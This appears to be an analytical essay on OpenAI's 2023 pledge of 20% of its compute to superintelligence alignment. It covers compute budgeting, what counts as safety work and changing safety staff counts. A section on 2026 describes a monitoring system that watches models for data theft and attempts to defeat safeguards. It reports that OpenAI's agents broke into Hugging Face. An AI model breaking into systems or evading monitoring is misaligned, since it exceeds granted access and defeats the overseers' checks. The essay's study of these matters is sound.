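Still, if the pledge can fairly be read as allowing OpenAI to deliver the compute late in the four years, nobody can show that OpenAI has broken it until the period ends in early July 2027. OpenAI also wouldn't find it hard to catch up. In the example, a company that had given 1% a year for three years would owe 67 units in the fourth. Even if it waited until the last six months of that year, it could deliver them with about 5% of its compute.

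Whether OpenAI planned to catch up matters even if it eventually does, because Kwon told the senators in July 2024 that it was still upholding the commitment. That could be true before OpenAI had delivered the compute, but only if it intended to deliver it. If OpenAI was giving alignment 1–2% in 2024 and did not intend to give more, Kwon's statement was false, even if OpenAI fulfils the pledge in 2027.

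The most convincing evidence of a plan would be a compute forecast or board paper from 2023 that showed alignment's share by year, with a jump towards the end. A contract reserving capacity for alignment in 2026 or 2027 would be nearly as good. Failing that, the quarterly budgets might show a running count of how much compute the company still owed. A company that intends to deliver a fixed total has to keep such a count, and someone would have had to transfer the balance to another team when OpenAI disbanded Superalignment. The written reasons for refusing the team's requests could be evidence for a plan if they mention saving compute for later, or against one if they mention needing it for products. A schedule drawn up after Kahn's article appeared in May 2024 would be much weaker evidence, because by then OpenAI had a reason to want one.

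## Promised, allocated and used compute

After a company promises compute for safety, managers have to put it in a budget, set chips aside and approve requests before a researcher can run an experiment. The amount can shrink at each step, so researchers may use far less compute than was budgeted.

### From a pledge to an experiment

A company pledges compute when it publicly commits to providing it. It budgets compute when managers assign an amount to a team for a period, such as a quarter, and reserves compute when it sets chips aside so that other teams can't keep them. Compute is available on request if a team can ask for more but someone can refuse. The team uses compute only when its programs run on the chips.

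Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs and pledges a fifth of them to safety. This quarter it budgets 1,500 for its safety team but reserves only 1,000, and a vice-president has to approve any use of the other 500. The team asks for them several times, and she always refuses. On average, the team uses half of its reserved GPUs.

| Step | GPUs | What the company can truthfully say | What the team can truthfully answer |
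|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged | 2,000 | "We have committed 20% of our GPUs to safety" | "This quarter's budget gives us 15%" |
| Budgeted | 1,500 | "We budgeted 15% for the team" | "A third of that depends on a vice-president" |
| Reserved | 1,000 | "The team has 1,000 GPUs that nobody else can take" | "Our main experiment needs 1,500 at once" |
| Available on request | 500 | "The team can ask for 500 more at any time" | "She has refused every request" |
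| Used | 500 | "The team uses only half of what we reserved for it" | "We can't start our main experiment without the rest" |

The company can truthfully say that the team may ask for 500 more GPUs. It would be false to say that the team has access to 1,500, because the vice-president never releases the last 500.

OpenAI used the verb "dedicating" in its 2023 announcement. People who dedicate a room to one purpose normally don't use it for others, so the most natural reading is that OpenAI would at least reserve the compute. Priority in a queue for compute, or permission to request it, would fall short of that.

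### Quotas, priority and pre-emption

Companies link GPUs into clusters that many teams share. A researcher submits a job, which is a program with a request for a number of GPUs, and software called a scheduler determines where and when each job runs. One scheduler, Slurm, is so common that *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025) calls it the de facto foundation for modern GPU clusters.

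A team can get compute on a cluster through a quota or through priority access. A quota, in the strict sense, is a fixed amount of compute that the company reserves for the team. Priority access puts the team's jobs near the front of the queue but doesn't guarantee any amount of compute. Schedulers often enforce priority through pre-emption, stopping a less important job to free its chips for a more important one.

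A compute quota can be a limit rather than a guarantee. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta research clusters with about 24,000 GPUs between them. Each group of users has a quota, which caps how much it can use but doesn't guarantee that amount. The scheduler, Slurm, tries to run jobs in order of priority, which depends on the project's allocation and the job's age, among other things. After two hours, a job can be pre-empted, meaning stopped to make room for a higher-priority one. About 10% of jobs on the larger cluster were pre-empted, and a job that saves its progress every hour loses half an hour of work on average when it is stopped. If a company with this system said that its safety team had a quota of 20%, the statement could be true even if the team got 2%.

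OpenAI's own system in early 2021 was closer to a strict quota. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021), researchers had begun to struggle to get all the capacity allocated to them as the company's clusters grew. Its engineers built a service that read a list of teams and their allocations, then labelled each team's share of machines. Lower-priority jobs could ignore the labels, which let teams borrow each other's capacity. This account predates the pledge by more than two years, and OpenAI may have changed the system since. But in 2021, researchers there could fail to get their full allocation for technical reasons, without any executive turning them down.

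Many large jobs also need all their GPUs at the same time. OpenAI gave the example of two experiments that each need a whole cluster. If the scheduler gives half the machines to each, neither can start and the cluster sits idle. Engineers avoid this with gang scheduling, which gives a job either all the GPUs it needs or none. A safety team with 1,000 GPUs may therefore be unable to run an experiment that needs 1,500.

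### High priority without chips, and chips without jobs

A team can be first in the queue and still get very little compute. Suppose the company with 10,000 GPUs uses 9,000 of them to train its next model, and managers don't let other jobs interrupt the run, which lasts three months. The safety team has the highest priority on the remaining 1,000. Its main experiment needs 1,500, so it can't start until the training run ends. In the meantime, the team runs smaller jobs that use 200 GPUs on average, or 2% of the company's chips. An executive could say that no team ranks above safety in the queue, while the safety team could say that it waited three months to do its most important work, and both would be telling the truth.

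Something similar happens in real clusters, although the best documented case involves low-priority jobs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that evaluation jobs, which test models' performance, waited longer than any other kind, even though they typically needed fewer than four GPUs and finished soonest. The operators had reserved most of the GPUs for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and evaluations ran on what was left. Evaluations made up most of the jobs in both clusters but used only 0.8% of the resources in one of them, so a company in that position could truthfully say that most of its jobs were evaluations while giving them very little compute.

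Managers can also give the large training run the highest priority. At Meta, Kokolis and colleagues found that large jobs tended to have high priority and small ones the lowest. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and went back into the queue 35 times, and its restarts pre-empted other work 548 times.

A high-priority job doesn't always run first. *Two-Layer Evolutionary Scheduling for Machine Learning Jobs in Multi-Cluster Environments* (2026) treats a user's priority as a weight on the time a job spends waiting. The scheduler puts more emphasis on shortening the wait of a heavily weighted job, but it may still run others first. The paper also warns that some methods favour short jobs that need few resources, which can leave large jobs queuing for a very long time. Under such a method, a safety team with a few large experiments could wait longer than a team with hundreds of small ones.

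In the opposite case, a team has plenty of chips but leaves many of them idle. Suppose the company reserves the full 2,000 GPUs for its safety team, which spends the quarter writing code and preparing data and uses only 400 on average. The company can truthfully say that it gave safety 20% of its GPUs, and a critic that safety used 4%. The critic's figure isn't evidence of a broken promise here. But idle chips don't prove that a team had enough. The team in the table left half of its reservation idle because its main experiment was too big to run even on the full reservation.

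Reserved chips can also sit idle while they wait for a large job to start. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) simulated a cluster using records of real jobs. At 18:00 the scheduler was told of a large training run due at 22:00 and began keeping more than 1,200 machines free for it. The share of machines with jobs fell from 90% to below 50%. This idle time gives companies a good reason to lend out reserved chips. If the safety team's 1,600 idle GPUs ran another team's jobs, the company's allocation records would list them under safety and its usage records would list them under the other team. Both sets of records would be accurate, but only the usage records would show what the chips were used for.

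It is unrealistic to expect a team to use every GPU-hour it has. Kokolis and colleagues described two Meta clusters as fully loaded, though the clusters' average utilisation was 83% and 85%. Some of the hours that count as used also produce nothing, because a job can hold its chips while it restarts after a crash or repeats lost work. A safety team that uses 85% of its quota is doing about as well as Meta's researchers did.

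### Budgets and refusals at OpenAI

Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team had trouble at two of the steps in the table, the budget and the requests. They said OpenAI allocated the team far less than the promised 20% in its quarterly compute budget. Between budget meetings, researchers with new projects could ask for "flex" compute, which was GPU capacity beyond their budget. The sources said higher-ups routinely rejected the team's flex requests.

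Bob McGrew, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals. Murati and others at the company took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn's requests for comment. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Refusing flex requests doesn't break a promise by itself, since a company that approved every request would soon run out of chips. Kahn's article doesn't give the number or size of the team's requests, or how often executives refused other teams, so readers can't tell whether this team was treated worse than the rest. The refusals matter mainly because the budget was already far below 20%. OpenAI could have used flex compute to make up some of the difference, and by these accounts it chose not to.

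The account also makes two innocent explanations less likely. If the team had been waiting for a large training run to finish, its members would have complained about the queue, but they described executives rejecting their requests. And a team with plenty of suitable chips sitting idle would have had little reason to keep asking for more.

Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after the board fight of November 2023, but one said it had been there from the start. The sources also said the team had lost Sutskever, the only person with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute.

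Both accounts could be broadly true, because a situation can start badly and then get worse, but they suggest different causes. If the team had most of what it needed until November, OpenAI may have intended to honour the pledge and then neglected it once the team lost its advocate. If the trouble began in July, internal politics after the board fight can't be the main explanation, and it is more likely that nobody ever budgeted the promised amount. All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received close to 20%, which favours the second explanation, unless OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute late in the four years.

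William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, made a similar complaint under his own name. In the *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), presented to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September, he said that the Superalignment team's leaders and many of its most important researchers had quit after "struggling to get the resources they needed". He used "we" when describing the team's work, which suggests that he took part in it.

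Saunders gave no figure and didn't mention compute, so "resources" may include staff or money. He compared what the team got with what it needed, while Kahn's sources compared what it got with what OpenAI had promised. A team could receive the full 20% and still have too little for its research. His testimony is good evidence that people on the team felt short of resources, and it makes Leike's complaint about compute more credible. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's letter to the five senators, which was about safety work across the whole company.

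### Old chips and new chips

A count of GPUs can overstate a team's compute if the GPUs are old. In the New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a researcher on the Superalignment team said most of its compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was reserving better hardware for profitable work. OpenAI disputes this, according to the magazine.

The denial directly follows the claim about profitable work, and nothing in the passage indicates that OpenAI also denies putting the team on its oldest cluster. Both sides could be right if OpenAI gave its newest chips to the researchers training its next model and left other research on older machines. It might have done this because a large training run needs thousands of fast chips in one place. In OpenAI's 2021 setup, separate clusters couldn't communicate, so a team couldn't have run one large job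 across old chips in one cluster and new chips in another. Whether training the next model counts as profitable work depends partly on how the term is defined, since the model earns nothing during training but the company sells access to it afterwards.

The researcher didn't name the chips, but Nvidia's datasheets give an idea of how much an older generation can matter. The A100 can do up to 312 trillion operations a second in a number format common in AI training (Nvidia, 2021). Its successor, the H100, can do about 989 trillion, which makes it about 3.2 times as fast on paper. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion, more than six times the A100's figure, but the two aren't comparable because the H100's assumes "sparsity", a technique that speeds up calculations by setting some of a model's numbers to zero. A footnote explains that the speed is half as high without it.

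Suppose the company with 10,000 GPUs has 2,000 A100s and 8,000 H100s, and the 1,000 chips that it reserves for its safety team are all A100s. In trillions of operations a second, the peak capacities are:

> Whole fleet: 2,000 × 312 + 8,000 × 989 = 8,536,000
>
> Safety team: 1,000 × 312 = 312,000

The team has 10% of the chips but only 3.7% of the fleet's peak capacity. If it uses its chips half the time, it uses 1.8% of that capacity. The company could truthfully say that it had reserved a tenth of its GPUs for the team, and the team could truthfully say that it had used less than a fiftieth of the company's computing power. The other chips wouldn't run all the time either. If they ran 85% of the time, as at Meta, the team's chips would do about 2.2% of the fleet's computing, assuming every chip works at peak speed whenever it is running.

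Chips seldom reach their peak speed in practice, and the H100's advantage over the A100 depends on the job. Nvidia projected that H100s would train a model the size of GPT-3 up to four times as fast as the previous generation, partly because of a faster network. At that ratio, the team's 1,000 A100s would provide 2.9% of the fleet's compute. The H100's advantage is much smaller for jobs that spend most of their time fetching data from memory, as running a language model often does. It reads its memory about 1.6 times as fast as the best A100, and on that measure the team would have 6.6% of the fleet's capacity.

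Using only old chips also limits how much compute a company can deliver. If this company gave its safety team all 2,000 A100s, it could say that the team had 20% of its GPUs, but the team would have only 7.3% of its peak capacity. To reach 20% by FLOP, the company would also need to give the team more than 1,000 H100s. OpenAI's pledge didn't specify a unit, so it allows counting chips, but few readers would have expected "20% of the compute" to mean the slowest 20% of the chips.

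The researcher's remark also affects how to interpret the reported 1–2%. If that figure was a share of chips or GPU-hours, the team's share of FLOP was probably even lower, because most of its chips were slow. If the figure was already adjusted for speed, the old cluster partly explains why it was so low, and adjusting again would count the same disadvantage twice.

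## What counts as safety work

The Superalignment team reportedly received little compute. Whether other teams made up for this depends on which of their work counts towards the pledge, and that depends on what the pledge was for.

### Three purposes

People have described the pledge as having three different purposes. The narrowest is superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI named in its 2023 announcement. A wider one is AI safety research in general, which US senators asked about in their letter and which includes research on making current models less harmful. The widest is all of a company's safety activity, including routine work such as filtering users' requests and securing the company's computers. Altman's phrase "safety efforts across the entire company", in the post that NDTV reproduced, most naturally means the widest of these.

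Each purpose includes the narrower ones. The table shows where some common activities belong.

| Activity | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety research | All safety activity | How it can help the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight research: using AI to help people judge the work of other AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Better judgements make training more effective |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | Yes, if researchers want methods that will work on much smarter systems | Yes | Yes | Engineers can find and fix faults |
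| Training from human feedback: adjusting a model towards answers that people prefer | Only research on extending it to tasks people can't judge | Research on new methods | Yes | The model follows instructions better |
| Dangerous-capability tests: checking, for example, whether a model can hack into computers | Rarely | Developing new tests | Yes | Tests of hacking also measure coding skill |
| Misuse filters: blocking harmful requests and answers | No | Designing new filters | Yes | Fewer people abuse the service |
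| Monitoring of AI agents: checking what models do when they work on their own | Only research on monitoring much smarter systems | Designing new monitors | Yes | Monitors catch costly mistakes |
| Security: keeping intruders out and AI systems in | Rarely | Designing new defences | Yes | It protects trade secrets |

Oversight research and interpretability were both in the 2023 research plan, so they clearly belong under superintelligence alignment. Some of the other placements are debatable.

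Several rows separate research from operation. Engineers design a filter once, but the company runs it repeatedly, so the compute it needs grows with the number of users. A company with a popular product could use more compute on safety every year without starting any new research projects.

Training from human feedback is the hardest activity to classify. AIwire reported in 2023 that it was one of three main parts of the work of OpenAI's earlier alignment team, which Leike led. But in the Superalignment announcement, he and Sutskever listed it among the current techniques that "will not scale to superintelligence", because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Using it to train ChatGPT is therefore alignment work by OpenAI's earlier description, but it doesn't solve the problem that the pledge was meant to address. The new team also planned to find ways for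 AI systems to help people give feedback, which does address that problem.

### Work that also improves the product

Customers and safety researchers want many of the same things from a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes training models to be more honest about their actions, capabilities and limitations. A model that reports when it hasn't finished a task is easier to oversee and is also a better product. OpenAI would presumably have paid for some of this training even if it had no interest in safety.

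The overlap between safety and capability research affects what a promised share of compute achieves. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, safety research produces knowledge that makes a later catastrophe less likely. Gan found that the company lost little by committing to a constant safety share before anyone knew how well safety research would work, unless that research also made the AI more capable. The model is too simple to show how much a real company would lose, but it shows why a company's safety share is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the work also makes its AI more capable.

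Accountants call an expense that serves two purposes a joint cost, and they can divide it in several ways. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute for research. It uses 40 for work that helps only safety, 900 for work that only makes its models more capable, and 60 for training from human feedback, which it considers equally useful for safety and capability. It would have used 45 of those 60 units to improve its product even if it had no concern for safety.

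| Rule for the 60 shared units | Units counted as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as safety | 100 | 10% |
| Split them evenly | 70 | 7% |
| Count only the 15 that the company wouldn't otherwise have spent | 55 | 5.5% |
| Count them all as capability | 40 | 4% |

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, recommend the last rule. They want companies to publish how they divide their compute and to count any work that makes AI more capable as capability work, even if it also helps safety. They admit that the boundary is hard to define exactly. They want outsiders to be able to verify that a company has slowed down, so their main concern is that the company could pass off capability research as safety research.

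Their rule is too strict for a pledge like OpenAI's. Much oversight research also makes models more useful, and Sutskever and Leike clearly meant to include it. For a promise of extra resources, it makes more sense to count only the compute that the company wouldn't otherwise have used. But only the company can estimate how much it would have used anyway, and it has a reason to guess low. It could avoid much of the argument by reporting shared work as a separate item, so readers could apply whichever rule they prefer.

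### Whether the pledge covered safety across the company

Kwon told the senators that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company. This was a claim about both who could use the compute and what they could use it for.

He was right about who could use the compute. In OpenAI's July 2023 announcement, Sutskever and Leike wrote that they expected "many teams to contribute", with work ranging from new methods to deployment. Leike told Wiblin the same month that the compute wasn't necessarily for his team.

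The claim about what the compute was for is much weaker. In the announcement, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The next sentence, about many teams, calls "getting this right" critical to the company's mission, and "this" most naturally means that problem. Further down, OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. Kahn, writing in Fortune (2024), also took the pledge's purpose to be controlling superintelligence.

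In OpenAI's defence, the sentence about existing work describes the team rather than the compute, so it doesn't strictly exclude current models from the 20%. The mention of deployment also suggests that some contributing teams would work on products. Sutskever and Leike planned to "use today's models to study many of these problems empirically", so an experiment on ChatGPT could count if its purpose was to test a method for controlling much smarter systems.

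Even if many OpenAI teams contribute, the promised compute is still limited to one purpose, aligning superintelligence. Product teams could use it to help with that, but blocking abusive requests to ChatGPT wouldn't count.

Kwon's version would also have made the pledge easier to keep. OpenAI was already working on misuse and the safety of current models in July 2023. If that work counted, the company could have met part of its commitment on the first day without reassigning any GPUs. Leike clearly expected more, since he told Wiblin that the pledge was more than three times what OpenAI had previously spent on alignment.

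Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, changed his mind on part of this question. Soon after Kwon's letter, he accused OpenAI of gaslighting by denying what everyone remembered. He admitted he hadn't found an explicit statement that the compute was for the Superalignment team, but said that as far as he knew, everyone had understood it that way, including people at OpenAI.

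He later corrected himself and accepted Kwon's point about teams, writing that OpenAI had committed the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to the Superalignment team. But he still disagreed with Kwon about the compute's purpose. He thought the commitment excluded the work of the group that turns trained models into products, and the shorter-term work of the teams responsible for current models and for dangerous-capability tests. He also thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the commitment by giving the Superalignment team neither the compute nor a plan for when it would come.

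I think Stein-Perlman's second position is right. Under the announcement, several teams could use the compute, but only to align superintelligence. OpenAI can therefore answer the reports of a shortfall by showing that other teams did a lot of that work, but not by adding up everything it spent on safety.

### The 20% overhead of 2026

OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 shows how much the choice of purpose can matter. In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI described a system that watches its models for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. Small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within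 30 minutes.

OpenAI estimated the overhead of monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" (inference means running a model rather than training it), so the 20% is not a share of all its compute. The company requires monitoring for evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a newer model, it also requires monitoring whenever the model runs with tools. Constantin pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much of its total compute is monitored.

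An overhead of 20% is also less than 20% of the total, because the total includes the overhead. If the monitored work takes 100 units and the monitoring adds 20, monitoring is a sixth of the 120 units. If OpenAI monitors only half of its other work, 100 units of that work require only 10 units of monitoring:

> All other work monitored: 20 ÷ (100 + 20) = 16.7%
>
> Half of the other work monitored: 10 ÷ (100 + 10) = 9.1%

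If OpenAI monitors a tenth of its other work, monitoring takes about 2% of its compute. At this rate of overhead, the share can't exceed 16.7%, even if OpenAI monitors everything else it does.

The calculation treats all the monitored compute as inference, which overstates how much compute monitoring adds to training. In reinforcement learning, a model runs inference to attempt tasks, and the company then adjusts the model based on the results. If the attempts take half of a training run's compute, monitoring them adds 10% to the run's total compute. OpenAI also cautioned that the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation.

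Running this monitoring system is a safety activity, and designing it was probably safety research, but little of the compute it uses day to day would count as superintelligence alignment. OpenAI listed monitoring and alignment as separate safeguards. Monitoring detects bad behaviour, whereas alignment makes it less likely. Some of what OpenAI learns from monitoring may help researchers align future systems, but that doesn't make all of the monitoring alignment research.

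If the pledge covered all safety activity, OpenAI could count this compute towards it without doing any new research. By Friar's figures, a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023 is about 40 megawatts. If OpenAI had used this system on its 2025 compute of about 1.9 gigawatts, the overhead would have reached 40 megawatts once the company monitored around 11% of its other work. On the fixed-reservation reading, that would meet the whole pledge for as long as the monitoring ran.

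There is no evidence that OpenAI has counted monitoring this way. Its August statement doesn't mention the 2023 pledge, and the company had an obvious separate reason for the monitoring, which it introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But the example shows why a safety share of 20% wouldn't prove that OpenAI had kept its promise.

### Anthropic's 6%

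In September 2026, Anthropic, a rival AI developer, published its own figures for the share of AI research computing power that goes to safety work. The share was about 6% in a sample week in July, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI itself, it was 12%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates the sample to 13–20 July.

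The base here is research compute, which excludes the chips used to answer customers' questions. Dean and Larsen's proposal shows how much this can matter with an invented company. The company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for research that does little to make AI more capable, and 4% for classifiers that check for misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the research that does little for capability is about safety, safety gets 5.9% of research compute but only 4% of all compute. Counting the classifiers as safety raises its share of all compute to 8%. These percentages are only illustrative, and Anthropic's own division may be quite different.

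Anthropic's 6% is hard to compare with the 1–2% reported for OpenAI's Superalignment team. Anthropic gave the share of its research compute that went to safety work across the company, while the former OpenAI staff gave one team's share of all compute. If Anthropic used half of its compute for research, its 6% would be 3% of the total. The figures are also more than two years apart.

Anthropic was stricter than it had to be about joint costs. Soni reported that when compute helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work and called its figures conservative for this reason. In the earlier example, this rule would give a safety share of 4% rather than 7% or 10%. Anthropic's rule is probably still more generous than Dean and Larsen's, which would also exclude work that mainly helped safety but made models slightly more capable.

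The 6% figure doesn't show which of the three purposes the work served. Anthropic also screens every action of the AI agents on its main internal platform, where about 30,000 were working at any one time in August. If the 6% includes similar screening in July, some of that compute was used for routine operation rather than research.

Safety work took 6% of the compute for all of Anthropic's research and 12% of the compute for the part that AI carried out, so the two figures aren't the ends of a range. Both would be true if, for example, AI carried out a quarter of the research, measured by compute, and safety work took 4% of the rest. Yet in the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that between 6% and 12% of the company's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. That wording replaces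 research compute with computing resources in general, and safety work with monitoring, which is only part of it. A reader who saw only this report might think that Anthropic used 6–12% of all its compute to monitor its models.

For now, Anthropic is the only source for the figure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor key metrics such as these. They could check whether one week in July was typical and how Anthropic decided which projects counted as safety. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of its investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

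## Counting safety staff when teams change

A reorganisation can change several counts of safety staff at once, and some may rise while others fall to zero. Counting staff is still the obvious alternative if compute is a poor measure of work that depends on human expertise, because companies know whom they employ and a person is a more familiar unit than a GPU-hour.

### Five counts of the same people

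A company can count the members of a named team, or everyone who does a certain kind of work, whichever team they belong to. It can convert either number into full-time equivalents. Former employees more often count the people who left the company over some period. The net change in staff also includes hiring and transfers, so it can be positive in a year with many departures.

Suppose a company has 30 people on long-term safety, meaning the control of future AI systems, and 100 on product safety. Over a year, 14 of the 30 leave the company. The company closes the long-term team, moves the other 16 people to other safety teams, and hires 40 people for product safety.

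| Count | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the long-term team | 30 | 0 | −100% |
| People on long-term safety, if the 16 keep their subject | 30 | 16 | −47% |
| People on long-term safety, if the 16 change subject | 30 | 0 | −100% |
| Full-time equivalents on long-term safety, if the 16 give it half their time | 30 | 8 | −73% |
| All safety staff | 130 | 156 | +20% |

A former employee can truthfully say that nearly half of the long-term safety staff have left, while an executive can truthfully say that the company has a fifth more safety staff than a year ago. An organisation chart won't show whether any of the 16 still work on long-term safety, because that depends on what they now do day to day.

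Transfers are easy to count twice. If all 16 move to product safety, that team grows from 100 to 156, and its manager can say that 56 people joined it, though only 40 of them are new to safety work. If the company's "40 new people" had included the 16, it would have hired only 24 and would have 140 safety staff, a rise of less than 8%.

The number of departures also needs to be compared with the number of staff. The 14 departures are 47% of the long-term staff but 11% of all safety staff. Neither percentage shows whether 14 is unusual. If a tenth of the company's employees leave in a normal year, three of the 30 long-term staff would probably have left anyway. The rest of the company may also be growing faster than safety. If the company grew from 1,000 to 2,000 employees in the same year, safety's share of the staff fell from 13% to about 8%.

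### Kokotajlo's estimate

The example's numbers for long-term staff match a real estimate. In August 2024, Goldman reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only about 16 were left. OpenAI uses "AGI" for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The estimate came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left the company in April. He didn't think the departures were coordinated and described them as people "individually giving up".

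Kokotajlo counted people by the kind of work they did, whatever team they were on. He also seems to have been following one group over time, which could only shrink because later hires wouldn't be part of it. If OpenAI had hired ten people for AGI safety during those months, the total would have fallen from 30 to 26. Goldman's article neither mentions nor rules out such hires.

Outsiders can check much of the estimate. Goldman named eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike did, including the co-founder John Schulman. If all ten were among the 30, most of the roughly 14 departures are publicly known. The total of 30 is harder to check because it depends on whom Kokotajlo counted as working on AGI safety. Kahn had put the Superalignment team alone at roughly 25 people when OpenAI closed it in May. Unless one of these figures is badly wrong, Kokotajlo can't have included many people from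 the company's other safety teams. If he had used a wider definition that covered 60 people, the same 14 departures would have been less than a quarter of the total.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The spokesperson gave no staff numbers and didn't deny Kokotajlo's, so the two statements don't conflict. Kokotajlo gave a better defence of the company when he said that some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

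### AGI Readiness and Campbell's testimony

OpenAI closed another long-term safety team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. The team advised the company on its own capacity to handle increasingly powerful AI and on the world's readiness for it, NBC DFW reported. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced the closure and his own departure. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the company divided the others among several teams, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. Some of the team's projects were to go to a new team called Mission Alignment, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*.

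In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, testified about the team's closure when Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that team members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. She also told the jury that about half of her team had left rather than take another job there. She had already written in her 2024 farewell message to colleagues that she couldn't see a place to continue her kind of work at OpenAI.

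The report of Campbell's testimony says she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband the Superalignment team, but this is wrong because OpenAI had disbanded it that May. The jury later sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But Musk had sued over whether OpenAI's leaders abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Campbell could have continued her research there.

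OpenAI could truthfully have said that it gave everyone on the team a chance to stay, and Campbell could truthfully say that the company had no place for her work. Her departure was voluntary, and personnel records would presumably list it that way, but she left because the company had stopped supporting the work in the form she wanted.

### The case for spreading safety staff around

Closing a separate team may still be good for safety. Several AI safety experts told The Information's Holmes that separating the Superalignment team from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". A central team can also become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Researchers who sit with the engineers can raise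 a problem while a model is still easy to change.

Like OpenAI, Google and Meta have dispersed their safety staff and argued that safety work belongs throughout the company, as Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted. Critics respond that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work the resources it needs and a say in decisions. But if Kahn's sources are right about the Superalignment team, even a dedicated team can't count on getting resources.

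Spreading safety researchers across product teams also makes them harder to count. If 16 researchers belong to a team that does only safety work, they amount to about 16 full-time equivalents. Once each reports to a different product manager with a launch date to meet, they might do the safety work of 14 full-time staff or of 3, and the company may not know which. Critics who see only that the team is gone will tend to overstate the loss, while an executive who still counts 16 people may be understating it.

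### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft went through a similar dispute before OpenAI made its pledge. In March 2023, Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that the company had eliminated the ethics and society team in its AI organisation. The team helped product designers apply Microsoft's AI principles. At its largest, in 2020, it had roughly 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and Microsoft laid off those remaining members on 6 March.

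Microsoft told Platformer in a statement that "over the past six years" it had increased the number of people in its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its AI principles into practice. It gave no figure. The Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules for AI, was still active.

The statement and the closure are compatible. The team fell from 30 people to seven mostly because members transferred elsewhere in Microsoft, and the company's larger count may include some of them. The claim also covers six years, so it could be true despite a recent drop. A company could say the same thing if its responsible-AI staff grew from 100 to 350 in five years and then fell to 320 in the sixth. Microsoft also included "along with all of us at Microsoft" when it described who was accountable, which makes it hard to tell whom it was counting.

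The remaining disagreement was about what the team did. Former members said that people in product groups would read the central office's principles and not know how to apply them, and that the ethics and society team had shown them how. Adding people to the central office wouldn't replace that work. To answer this objection, Microsoft would have to identify who in the product teams had taken it over.

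An earlier assurance is harder to defend. After the October reorganisation, John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president for AI, told the team, "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving." He may have believed this, but five months later the team no longer existed. He also said the central group was handing over its "abilities and responsibilities" to product teams, so even by his own account the seven who stayed kept the team's name while its work moved elsewhere.

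### Mission Alignment and Preparedness

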